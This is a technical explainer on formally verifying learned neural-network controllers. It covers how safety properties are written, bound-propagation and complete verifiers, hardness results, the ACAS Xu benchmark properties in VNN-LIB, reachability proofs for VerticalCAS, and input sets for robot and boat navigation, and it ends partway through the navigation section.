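# Formal safety properties for learned controllers: state constraints, forbidden actions and the output layer

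## How a safety property for a learned controller is written

A learned controller is a neural network trained to steer a physical or simulated system. In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error. It acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the scores. Researchers have trained such controllers for aircraft collision avoidance, mobile robots, emergency braking and spacecraft docking, where one bad output can wreck a vehicle. A formal safety property states precisely what the controller must never do, and formal verification is the attempt to prove that the controller satisfies the property in every situation it covers.

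The *state* is the full condition of the system at one moment. For a robot, that is its position, its speed and the positions of the obstacles. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller, such as a ring of distance readings. The *action* is the controller's output, such as a steering angle or a choice between left, right and forward. The *policy* is the trained network that maps an observation to an action. When the sensors deliver the whole state, the state and the observation are the same, and much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably.

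Training raises a controller's average reward, which can be high even if the controller occasionally fails disastrously. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks. On the simpler task, a two-dimensional world with obstacles, the five best policies succeeded in 91 to 97% of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials. Yet for each of these policies, a verifier (a program that looks for proofs and counterexamples) found an input on which the policy behaves unsafely. A policy that collides once in 200 trials on average still has about a 60% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. In a separate measurement in the same paper, the five policies had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62%.

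A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and most of what people want from a neural network can't be stated exactly. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a network to classify animals. "Drive well" is also hard to formalise, but a narrower requirement such as "do not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead" can be written as a few inequalities.

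### The input set and the forbidden output set

Those inequalities describe two sets. The *input set* $X$ is the bounded set of observations or states over which the property must hold, and the *forbidden output set* $Y$ contains the network outputs that must not occur for any input in $X$. Writing $f$ for the policy, the property is

$$f(x) \notin Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

The verifier checks whether any $x$ in $X$ has $f(x)$ in $Y$. Such an $x$ is a counterexample, a concrete situation that an engineer can replay. If the verifier proves that no such $x$ exists, it has proved the property.

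The input set is usually a box, with one interval for each input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the typical case as a neighbourhood around one nominal state, wide enough to cover sensor noise or state estimation errors.

The form of $Y$ depends on what the network outputs. Many policies produce *action scores*, one number for each available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest score (in some networks, the lowest). Because the choice depends on how the scores compare, the forbidden set has to be defined by comparisons between them. In the survey's navigation example, the outputs $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ stand for forward, left and right. With an obstacle ahead, the forbidden outputs are those where $y_0 \ge y_1$ and $y_0 \ge y_2$. The "or equal" matters if scores can tie, because under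 Bollig's rule for classifiers a tie goes to the lowest index, which here would be forward.

Some policies turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the same comparisons work as long as the controller takes the most probable action. If the controller instead samples an action from these probabilities, no such policy satisfies "never forward", because softmax never returns exactly zero. The property then has to limit the probability of going forward.

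Other policies output a *continuous command*, such as an acceleration, and then $Y$ is normally an upper or lower threshold on the output. The writer of the property must also specify the layer at which the threshold applies, since many networks squash the last layer's output with tanh or clip it to the actuator's range.

Bounding each output separately may not be enough to prove that one score is always higher than another. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) starts from this problem. Suppose $y_0$ ranges over $[0, 1]$ and $y_1$ always equals $y_0 + 0.5$. Then $y_1$ is always larger, but its range, $[0.5, 1.5]$, overlaps the range of $y_0$, so even perfect bounds on each output cannot prove it. The paper's solution is to split the input set into pieces until the two ranges no longer overlap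 on any piece. The alternative is to add a final linear layer that computes $y_1 - y_0$ and to bound that one number. Corsi et al. object that this means altering the network by hand and adds overhead. This objection is weaker now that newer tools routinely handle such output transformations.

### One decision or a whole run

The pair $(X, Y)$ describes a *single-decision property*, which concerns one evaluation of the network and involves no model of what happens next. A *closed-loop property* concerns the states that the system reaches when the policy acts on its environment step after step. Stating one requires a model of the dynamics, say $s_{t+1} = D(s_t, f(s_t))$, a set of starting states, and a state constraint such as a minimum distance. The property holds if no run from any starting state ever breaks the constraint.

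Neither kind of property implies the other. A policy can avoid choosing "forward" whenever an obstacle is ahead and still turn into a wall, and Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy that is robust at every step can fail over a long run as small errors compound. Conversely, the single-decision property can fail even though every run is safe, because the policy gives a forbidden output only in states that it never reaches in operation.

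Closed-loop properties take more work to prove than single-decision properties. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on that verifier, describes one method. It encloses all states reachable after one step in a box, uses that box as the next starting set, and repeats. Each box includes some states that the system cannot reach, and this excess tends to grow with the number of steps. Another method is to find a certificate, which is a function of the state, and check that it satisfies inequalities that imply the system never reaches a forbidden state. Both methods require bounding an expression over a box of inputs, as does proving a single-decision property.

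### Bounding the output: an example with two inputs

Finding the exact set of outputs $f(X)$ usually takes too much computation, so verifiers compute an *over-approximation*, a set $R$ that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. Comparing $R$ with $Y$ has three possible results.

- $R$ and $Y$ are disjoint. No input can produce a forbidden output, and the property is proved.
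- $R$ lies inside $Y$. Every input in $X$ violates the property.
- $R$ and $Y$ overlap. Nothing follows, because the overlap may consist entirely of impossible outputs. The usual response is to split $X$ into smaller sets and try again on each.

A network small enough to check by hand shows all the steps. It has two inputs $d$ and $v$, both between 0 and 1, and two hidden units of the most common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

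$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - v), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v - d), \qquad z = h_1 + h_2.$$

The raw output $z$, the value of the last linear layer, must not exceed 1.1. Here $X$ is the unit square and $Y$ is the set $z > 1.1$. At most one hidden unit is positive at a time, so $z = |d - v|$, which never exceeds 1 on the unit square. A human reader can therefore see quickly that the property is true. The problem is to get a program to prove it by a method that also works on networks no human can read.

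*Interval arithmetic* passes ranges through the network one operation at a time. The difference $d - v$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, as does $h_2$. Adding the two ranges gives $z$ between 0 and 2, which overlaps $Y$, so the result is undecided. In fact, $z$ cannot reach 2 because $d - v$ and $v - d$ cannot both equal 1, but interval arithmetic does not track the relationship between them.

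Splitting the input set at $d = 0.5$ lowers the bound on $z$ to 1.5, which is still above 1.1. In the lower half, $h_1$ is at most 0.5 and $h_2$ at most 1, and the upper half gives the same bound by symmetry. The number of further cuts needed depends on where they are made. Slicing only $d$, into $n$ equal strips, gives a bound of $1 + 1/n$, so reaching 1.1 takes ten strips. Cutting $v$ at 0.5 as well gives four squares, each with a bound of exactly 1, which completes the proof. Li and colleagues describe a simple rule that always cuts the longest side of a box, which would have picked $v$ for the second cut. They usually prefer a rule that cuts the input with the largest product of width and slope in the current linear bound, though it does not always do better.

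*Linear relaxation* needs no cut at all here. It encloses each nonlinear function between two linear ones. For a ReLU whose argument $a$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the upper line joins the two endpoints of the graph:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \le \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}.$$

The lower line is $\alpha a$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ the upper line is $(a + 1)/2$, so

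$$z \;\le\; \frac{d - v + 1}{2} + \frac{v - d + 1}{2} \;=\; 1.$$

Because the linear bounds keep $d$ and $v$ as symbols, the inputs cancel in the addition, the bound is 1, and one pass proves the property. Interval arithmetic replaces $d$ and $v$ with numbers before the addition, so they can't cancel. On large networks, alpha-beta-CROWN propagates linear bounds backwards from the output, layer by layer. Li and colleagues estimate that a pass takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient.

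If the limit were 0.9 instead, the property would be false, since $d = 1$ and $v = 0$ give $z = 1$. But no over-approximation for the whole square could lie inside $Y$, because most inputs are harmless. It is usually easier to show that a property is false by evaluating the network at well-chosen points than by bounding its outputs. The tutorial therefore recommends starting with a gradient-guided search for a counterexample, then computing bounds in a single pass, and splitting only if neither step settles the question.

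### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a violated property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. One pass of interval arithmetic or linear relaxation is sound but incomplete. Splitting the input set lets the verifier decide more properties, but there may be no useful limit on how many splits a property needs. Corsi and colleagues (2021) capped the splitting with a discretisation value, while alpha-beta-CROWN typically runs under a time limit and returns "unknown" when it expires.

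Completeness for ReLU networks comes from a different split, on whether each ReLU is active (it passes its argument on) or inactive (it returns 0). Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear. The two-input example has four patterns of active and inactive units. If only $h_1$ is active, then $d \ge v$ and $z = d - v$, which never exceeds 1.1 on the square. The same bound holds when only the other unit is active. In the remaining two patterns, $d = v$ and $z = 0$. The linear program for each pattern therefore has no solution, and together these four results prove the property.

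With $n$ ReLUs there can be $2^n$ patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method for linear programming to split on a ReLU only when necessary. On aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each, the splits were nested well under 300 deep. They also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a claimed counterexample has a form that can be checked quickly, the problem is at least as hard as any other with this property, and there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for it.

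The claim was right, but the proof had holes. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found two. The first concerns the evidence for a counterexample. Katz and colleagues took the input itself, but inputs are real numbers, and without a further argument nothing guarantees that a suitable one is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead, which leaves an ordinary linear program to solve. The second hole was in the encoding of logical formulas as networks. It relied on a small circuit meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, and the circuit let values in between through. The replacement computes

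$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which on the real line is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Apart from the constant, this is the two-input network above with one input fixed at a half. With these repairs the result stands, and it holds even for networks with just one layer of ReLUs. Strictly speaking, it is the search for a counterexample that is NP-complete. The mirror question, whether every input is safe, is coNP-complete, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) derives this for networks only four units wide.

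The two-input example is the single-edge case of a construction that makes exact verification hard in general. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) takes a graph, gives each node an input between 0 and 1, and adds up one copy of the two-ReLU network for every edge. The largest possible output is the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the nodes into two groups. Computing this number, known as MAX-CUT, is NP-hard. For three nodes joined in a triangle, the true maximum is 2, since no division cuts all three edges. The linear relaxation, which was exact for a single edge, gives 1 per edge and 3 in total, so one pass of linear bounds would fail to prove that the output stays below a limit of 2.5, even though it does.

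Soltanalian's main theorem indicates that such constructions do not depend on exact weights. Even after small random noise is added to every weight, no sound and complete verifier can run in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The theorem is about worst-case starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Many controllers have few inputs, but this helps only to a limited extent. Froese, Grillo and colleagues show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that the running time of plain enumeration has an exponent that grows with the number of inputs. They also show that no algorithm can do essentially better under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability is.

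A sound algorithm can still have an unsound implementation. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and Katz and colleagues listed better soundness guarantees as future work. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy in Reluplex's successor, Marabou. When Marabou finds no counterexample, it can produce a proof certificate for a checker to verify. The certificate is a tree of the cases Marabou examined, with a short algebraic reason why each is impossible. At the time, this option worked with only some of Marabou's features.

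### How the field divides

Marzari and colleagues classify the methods along three axes. The first is whether a method is formal or probabilistic; a probabilistic method bounds the chance of an unsafe action instead of excluding it. The second is temporal scope, which is "step-wise" for properties of a single decision and "multi-step" for closed-loop properties. The third is the strength of the guarantee, which can be sound and complete, sound only, or probabilistic. They also record whether a method applies to a trained policy without substantial reformulation.

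The survey also treats *enumeration* methods as a separate family with a different goal. They compute all the inputs in $X$ that lead to forbidden outputs, so an engineer can see where a policy fails and what share of the input set is unsafe. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a problem, which is generally thought harder than finding one.

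Only three of the methods in the survey's overview table are multi-step, and multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. For single-decision properties, the survey's runtime comparison shows bound propagation doing better than exact solvers as the number of properties grows. The best-developed tools therefore verify properties of one decision, and an operator who wants to know whether the vehicle will crash needs a further argument to extend the result to a whole run.

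### When SAT means safe and when it means unsafe

Many verifiers report their result as SAT (satisfiable) or UNSAT (unsatisfiable), but these terms have opposite meanings in different papers.

| Work | The output set describes | Property holds | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | what the solver searches for | UNSAT | SAT |
| Corsi and colleagues, 2021 | desired outputs | SAT | UNSAT |
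| Corsi and colleagues, 2024 | unwanted outputs | UNSAT | SAT |
| Li and colleagues | desired outputs | verified | falsified |
| Marzari and colleagues | unsafe outputs | no fixed word | violate |

The 2021 and 2024 papers share a first author but give SAT opposite meanings. In the 2021 paper, SAT means that the policy satisfies the property. The 2024 paper follows the convention of its solver, Marabou, in which the user enters constraints that describe bad behaviour and SAT means that some input meets them all.

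Mixing the two up can make an unsafe network look safe. Suppose a user of Marabou enters the *safe* condition from the two-input example, $z \le 1.1$. Marabou returns SAT, perhaps with $d = v = 0$ as the witness. This establishes only that at least one input is safe, which would be true of almost any network, including a dangerous one.

Marzari and colleagues' survey reverses the unsafe set in its navigation example. The survey defines $Y$ as the set of unsafe outputs and counts a property as violated when some input in $X$ leads into $Y$. The example gives $Y$ as $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$, which means that left or right scores higher than forward. With an obstacle ahead, that is the safe outcome. As written, a policy that always turns away would violate the property, while one that always drives straight on would satisfy it. The next sentence in the survey makes the intended meaning clear,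 because it counts the property as violated if any state in $X$ leads to the forward action. The correct forbidden set is therefore $y_0 \ge \max(y_1, y_2)$.

The survey also defines a violation inconsistently. For methods that search for a counterexample, a violation is one input in $X$ with an output in $Y$. For methods that compute output sets, the whole over-approximated set must lie inside $Y$. The survey presents these as two definitions of the same problem, but they disagree whenever a policy fails on only part of the input set. In the two-input example with the limit at 0.9, there is a violation under the first definition, at $d = 1$, $v = 0$, but none under the second, because the outputs also include harmless values near 0. Meeting the second condition shows that every input fails, but not meeting it leaves the property undecided.

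## Forbidden advisories in aircraft collision avoidance

The standard test case for single-decision properties is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published ten properties of its networks along with the verifier Reluplex, and developers still use these properties to compare verifiers. ACAS Xu advises one aircraft, the *ownship*, on how to avoid another, the *intruder*. It can issue five advisories: clear of conflict, which means no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

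Engineers trained these networks to reproduce the scores in a lookup table, rather than by trial and error. To build the table, they modelled encounters as a decision problem with known probabilities and solved it by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes to the expected cost of each advisory in each situation. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, and the 45 networks that can replace it total under 3 megabytes. Many policies from reinforcement learning also output action scores, so the properties would take the same form for them. But engineers can check a suspect advisory from these networks against the table, and they usually have no such reference for a policy trained by trial and error.

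Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two select the network: the previous advisory, which has five values, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The network's inputs are the other five quantities, which are the distance $\rho$ in feet, the intruder's bearing $\theta$ relative to the ownship's heading, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds in feet per second. Angles are in radians and increase counterclockwise, so a positive bearing is to the left. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and five output scores, and the system chooses the advisory with the *lowest* score.

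The networks take scaled inputs, so an input box in feet and radians needs converting before a verifier can use it. The conversion subtracts an offset and divides by a width. For example, ownship speed runs from 100 to 1,200, so its offset is 650, its width is 1,100, and the scaled value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For distance, the offset is 19,791.091 and the width is 60,261. The first two properties set the minimum distance at 55,947.691 feet because that value scales to exactly 0.6.

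| | Properties 1 and 2 | Property 3 | Property 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $\rho$ | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0 to 60,760 |
| scaled | 0.6 to 0.680 | −0.304 to −0.299 | −0.328 to 0.680 |
| Bearing $\theta$ | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | $-\pi$ to $-0.75\pi$ |
| scaled | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.010 to 0.010 | −0.5 to −0.375 |
| Heading $\psi$ | any | 3.10 to $\pi$ | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| scaled | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.493 to 0.5 | −0.016 to 0.016 |
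| Ownship speed | 1,145 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |
| scaled | 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.045 to 0.5 |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 60 | 960 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |
| scaled | −0.5 to −0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Forbidden output | 1: clear of conflict scores above 1,500; 2: it has the highest score | clear of conflict has the lowest score | any advisory except clear of conflict or weak left has the lowest score |

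### Thresholds and rankings

Property 1 covers a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship. The score for clear of conflict, $y_0$, must not exceed 1,500, so a single inequality, $y_0 > 1500$, defines the forbidden output set. The property doesn't determine the advisory. If clear of conflict scores 1,400 and a turn scores 1,300, the property holds but a turn is still advised, because the lowest score determines the advisory. The threshold must also be scaled to match the network's outputs, which turns 1,500 into about 3.991.

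Property 2 applies to the same encounters and compares the scores with each other. Clear of conflict must not have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five choices. The property still permits an unnecessary turn, because the system issues the advisory with the lowest score, and clear of conflict could have the second-lowest.

Property 3 constrains the advisory itself. The intruder is directly ahead, at most 1,800 feet away and flying towards the ownship, and the network must not advise clear of conflict. That advisory wins when its score is no higher than any of the others, so the forbidden output set is

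$$y_0 \le y_1 \;\wedge\; y_0 \le y_2 \;\wedge\; y_0 \le y_3 \;\wedge\; y_0 \le y_4.$$

Each condition is linear, since $y_0 \le y_1$ means $y_0 - y_1 \le 0$. An output is forbidden only if all four conditions hold, so the network complies if at least one turn scores strictly lower than clear of conflict. If clear of conflict ties for the lowest score, the output counts as a violation, which is the cautious choice. Softmax is unnecessary because it would not change the order of the scores. The scaling does not matter here either, because all five scores share one offset and one width.

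"Never advise A" therefore becomes one conjunction of four inequalities, while "always advise A" becomes a disjunction, because it fails if any of the other four scores is as low as A's. Property 5, which requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, has this second form, so a verifier has to rule out all four cases. Property 7 forbids a strong turn in either direction when vertical separation is large, so its forbidden set is the union of two conjunctions, one for each turn. Input sets can also be unions. Property 6 covers distant intruders on either side but not ahead, so its input set is two boxes.

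### Property 3 as a file

Verifiers read such properties in a format called VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes it as the de facto standard and as a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers. Property 3 looks like this, with comments after the semicolons:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)         ; distance
(declare-const X_1 Real)         ; intruder's bearing
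(declare-const X_2 Real)         ; intruder's heading
(declare-const X_3 Real)         ; ownship's speed
(declare-const X_4 Real)         ; intruder's speed
(declare-const Y_0 Real)         ; score: clear of conflict
(declare-const Y_1 Real)         ; scores: the four turns
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_3 Real)
(declare-const Y_4 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -0.303531156))   ; at least 1,500 feet away
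(assert (<= X_0 -0.298552812))   ; at most 1,800 feet away
(assert (>= X_1 -0.009549297))   ; directly ahead
(assert (<= X_1  0.009549297))
(assert (>= X_2  0.493380324))   ; flying towards the ownship
(assert (<= X_2  0.5))
(assert (>= X_3  0.3))           ; ownship at 980 or faster
(assert (<= X_3  0.5))
(assert (>= X_4  0.3))           ; intruder at 960 or faster
(assert (<= X_4  0.5))

(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))            ; clear of conflict scores
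(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))            ; no higher than any turn
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The first ten lines declare one variable for each input and output. The next ten define the input box, two lines per input, and the last four define the forbidden output set. Each comparison sign comes before the two terms it compares, and all the assertions must hold at once. The weights are in a separate network file, so the same property file can be used to check property 3 on any of the networks. The property file omits the previous advisory and $\tau$ because the choice of network fixes both.

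A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so UNSAT means the property is proved. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists this as a weakness of the format, because the writer has to negate the requirement by hand. The format is also limited in what it can express. It has no trigonometric functions, so the designers of a power-grid benchmark had to build trigonometric constraints into the network itself, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the language a formal grammar and semantics, and extends it to queries about several networks or hidden layers. The annual competition still took its properties in VNN-LIB in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition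 (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Results in 2017 and now

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU. Katz and colleagues' worked example amounts to the two-input network $z = |d - v|$ with $v$ fixed at 0. The question is whether $z$ can lie between 0.5 and 1 when $d$ is between 0 and 1. All variables start at 0, so Reluplex first raises $z$ to 0.5. Since $z$ is the sum of the two units' outputs, this step also raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, which violates the ReLU, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. This makes $d = 0.5$ and gives the second unit an input of −0.5, for which its output of 0 is already correct. Every constraint now holds, so $d = 0.5$ is a solution, found without splitting on whether a unit is active.

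On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs had failed to settle it. Once it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. In a preliminary test of eight simple queries, Reluplex solved each within 93 seconds. With four hours per query, the optimiser Gurobi solved three, and the logic solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

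Katz and colleagues then checked 171 combinations of a property and a network. They obtained 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and five runs timed out. Proving property 3 on all 42 networks they tried took just under eight hours in total. They proved property 1 on 41 networks in about 110 hours, and the runs on the other four timed out.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned property 2, which failed on all but one of the networks tested. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rate clear of conflict worst even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which means the property was too strict. The remaining counterexample, to property 8, was a real error. That property concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying in roughly the same direction, with a large vertical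 separation and a previous advisory of weak left. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which the network gave neither clear of conflict nor weak left. This output contradicted the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A single counterexample does not show how much of the input box is unsafe. Enumeration methods measure this, and have been applied to a related vertical network called VCAS.

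The competition's version of the set has 186 instances because it runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. That adds 15 combinations of property and network that Katz and colleagues left out, and a counterexample on one of these is not necessarily a defect. For example, they did not apply property 3 when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and vertical separation would last at least another minute. An aircraft may well not need to turn if the intruder is dead ahead but safely above it.

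Each instance now has a limit of 116 seconds, whereas some of the original runs took days. Alpha-beta-CROWN won overall in 2025. When the organisers allowed a rounding tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, it scored 1,600 points over 16 main benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so no other tool did better on ACAS Xu. With no tolerance it scored 1,566.9, still the highest total. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on linear bounds computed on graphics processors, combined with splitting. Wu and colleagues report that a newer search procedure replaced Reluplex as Marabou's default. MathWorks' commercial software documentation now includes the whole set as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

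Faster tools can still return incorrect results. The organisers needed a tolerance because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another, where rounding differed slightly. Under the strict check, they counted five incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the runner-up, NeuralSAT, across the main benchmarks, and none for alpha-beta-CROWN. They eventually want to require every tool to produce a checkable proof when it reports UNSAT.

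### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A correct advisory does not by itself prevent a collision. In property 3, the two aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. If the intruder holds its course, the aircraft will pass well within 500 feet of each other. At the same height this counts as a near midair collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal and 100 feet of vertical separation. All 42 networks satisfy property 3, but none of their advisories could help when the aircraft are at the same height. Such states belong to the losing set, the states from which no sequence of allowed actions avoids a forbidden state. Safety depends on whether earlier advisories keep the aircraft out of the losing set, a question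 Katz and colleagues left to future work.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, turn answers about single decisions into a closed-loop proof. They divide the state space into small boxes, or cells. For each cell $S$, a verifier determines the set $A_S$ of all advisories that the network could give somewhere in the cell. With $D$ for the dynamics, the states that can follow are

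$$\mathrm{Next}(S) = \{\, D(s, a) : s \in S,\ a \in A_S \,\}.$$

At each time step, the method takes every currently reachable cell $S$ and marks all cells that overlap $\mathrm{Next}(S)$ as reachable. This over-approximates the reachable set because the method treats every advisory in $A_S$ as possible everywhere in $S$, and marks a whole cell even if only part of it is reachable. Therefore, if no marked cell touches the forbidden region, no real run can enter that region.

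They demonstrated the method on VerticalCAS, a simplified system loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS advises the pilot to climb or descend, and here the system issues the advisory with the *highest* score. Its nine networks, one for each previous advisory, also compress a table computed by dynamic programming. The continuous state consists of the intruder's relative altitude $h$ and the ownship's climb rate, while $\tau$ is here the number of seconds until the aircraft lose *horizontal* separation. When $\tau$ reaches zero, the aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically.

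The division produced 3.65 million cells. Reluplex checked nine advisories in each, a total of 32.8 million queries, in 175 hours of processor time. Each query took about a fiftieth of a second, whereas a single ACAS Xu property could take hours, because these networks are smaller, with 100 ReLUs each, and bounds are tighter on a small cell. The reachable set started with every altitude and climb rate in the modelled range at $\tau = 40$ seconds, with no earlier alert, and did not touch the collision region at $\tau = 0$.

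The proof assumes that the intruder flies level throughout and that the pilot reacts at once, with an acceleration of up to $g/8$ in either direction when clear of conflict, between $g/4$ and $g/3$ after a first advisory, and $g/3$ after a strengthened one, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed accelerations up to $g/2$, the reachable set overlapped the collision region, so the method could no longer guarantee safety, although the overlap alone does not prove that a collision would occur. In their other example, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the method guaranteed success for disturbances up to 0.25, but the car still succeeded with disturbances of 0.5 in worst-case simulations.

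With pilot delays of up to three seconds, the system can reverse its advisories repeatedly until the aircraft come too close. An ownship just below the intruder may receive an advisory to descend while the pilot is still climbing. Once it is above the intruder, the system advises a climb, but by then the pilot may be following the earlier advisory to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that stops the system from reversing direction more than once, and with it the reachable set again stayed clear of the collision region. The guarantee therefore holds only for the networks combined with this rule.

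The model also checks altitude only at the moment when $\tau$ reaches zero. In a slow overtaking encounter, two aircraft can stay within 500 feet of each other horizontally for much longer, and the proof does not cover what happens during that time. The proof does not carry over to ACAS Xu either, whose networks have five continuous inputs. Dividing each input into 43 intervals, the number VerticalCAS uses for climb rate, would give about 147 million cells for each of the 45 networks.

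## Input sets and unsafe volume in robot navigation

A mobile robot that steers by range sensors typically has 8 to 21 inputs, more than an ACAS Xu network, and no lookup table of correct moves. Engineers rely instead on common-sense rules such as "if an obstacle is close on the left, do not turn left". To turn such a rule into an input set, they have to decide which readings count as close and how far the other inputs may vary, and these choices largely determine how useful a proof is.

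### One steering rule in full

*Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2021) trains policies for a small boat that monitors water quality. A lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, gives 15 readings across the half-circle ahead, from $x_0$ on the far left to $x_{14}$ on the far right, each scaled between 0 and 1. The network's last two inputs are the direction and distance of the target. The network scores seven moves: three right turns ($y_0$ to $y_2$), straight ahead ($y_3$) and three left turns ($y_4$ to $y_6$). Ten times a second, the boat makes the move with the highest score.

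One rule applies when an obstacle is near on the left. Wherever the target is, the boat must then go straight or turn right. "Near" means a reading below 0.24 at the sides or below 0.35 in front. Marchesini and her co-authors derived these limits from the boat's top speed, so that it still has room to turn away from a fixed obstacle. The input set is

$$x_0,\dots,x_4 \in [0,\,0.24], \quad x_5,\dots,x_9 \in (0.35,\,1], \quad x_{10},\dots,x_{14} \in (0.24,\,1],$$

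with the target's direction $x_{15}$ free in $[-1, 1]$ and its distance $x_{16}$ free in $[0, 1]$. (The paper lists $x_5$ both as near and as clear. This is probably a slip, because the mirror-image rule for the right has five near readings.) An output is forbidden if a left turn scores at least as high as every other kind of move:

$$\max(y_4, y_5, y_6) \ge \max(y_0, y_1, y_2, y_3).$$

For a verifier, this is a union of three conjunctions, one for each left turn, with four inequalities in each.

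The box is narrower than the rule in words because it requires all five left readings to be near. A thin post that shows up in only one or two beams falls outside it. To include such cases, an engineer would need five overlapping boxes, each with one left reading near and the other four free. The network also contains an LSTM layer, a memory that carries information from earlier readings into later decisions. The written rule bounds the 17 inputs but not this memory. Marzari and colleagues' survey lists policies with memory as an open problem, since verification would require knowing which memory states real sequences of readings can produce.

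### Four ways to choose the input set

The most ambitious choice is the full range of every sensor, which Corsi and colleagues used in their work on verification-guided shielding. In Particle World, their two-dimensional task, four sensors measure the distances $x_0$ to $x_3$ to the nearest obstacle on the right, on the left, above and below. The agent moves in the direction with the highest score, by 0.055 times that score. It must not move further than the free space allows, so for the rightward move the forbidden combination is

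$$y_0 \ge \max(y_1, y_2, y_3) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.055\,y_0 > x_0.$$

The second inequality, rather than the input set, now describes the danger by comparing the output with the input. If the right-hand reading is 0.02 and the agent selects "right" with a score of 0.5, the step is 0.0275 and the agent hits the obstacle.

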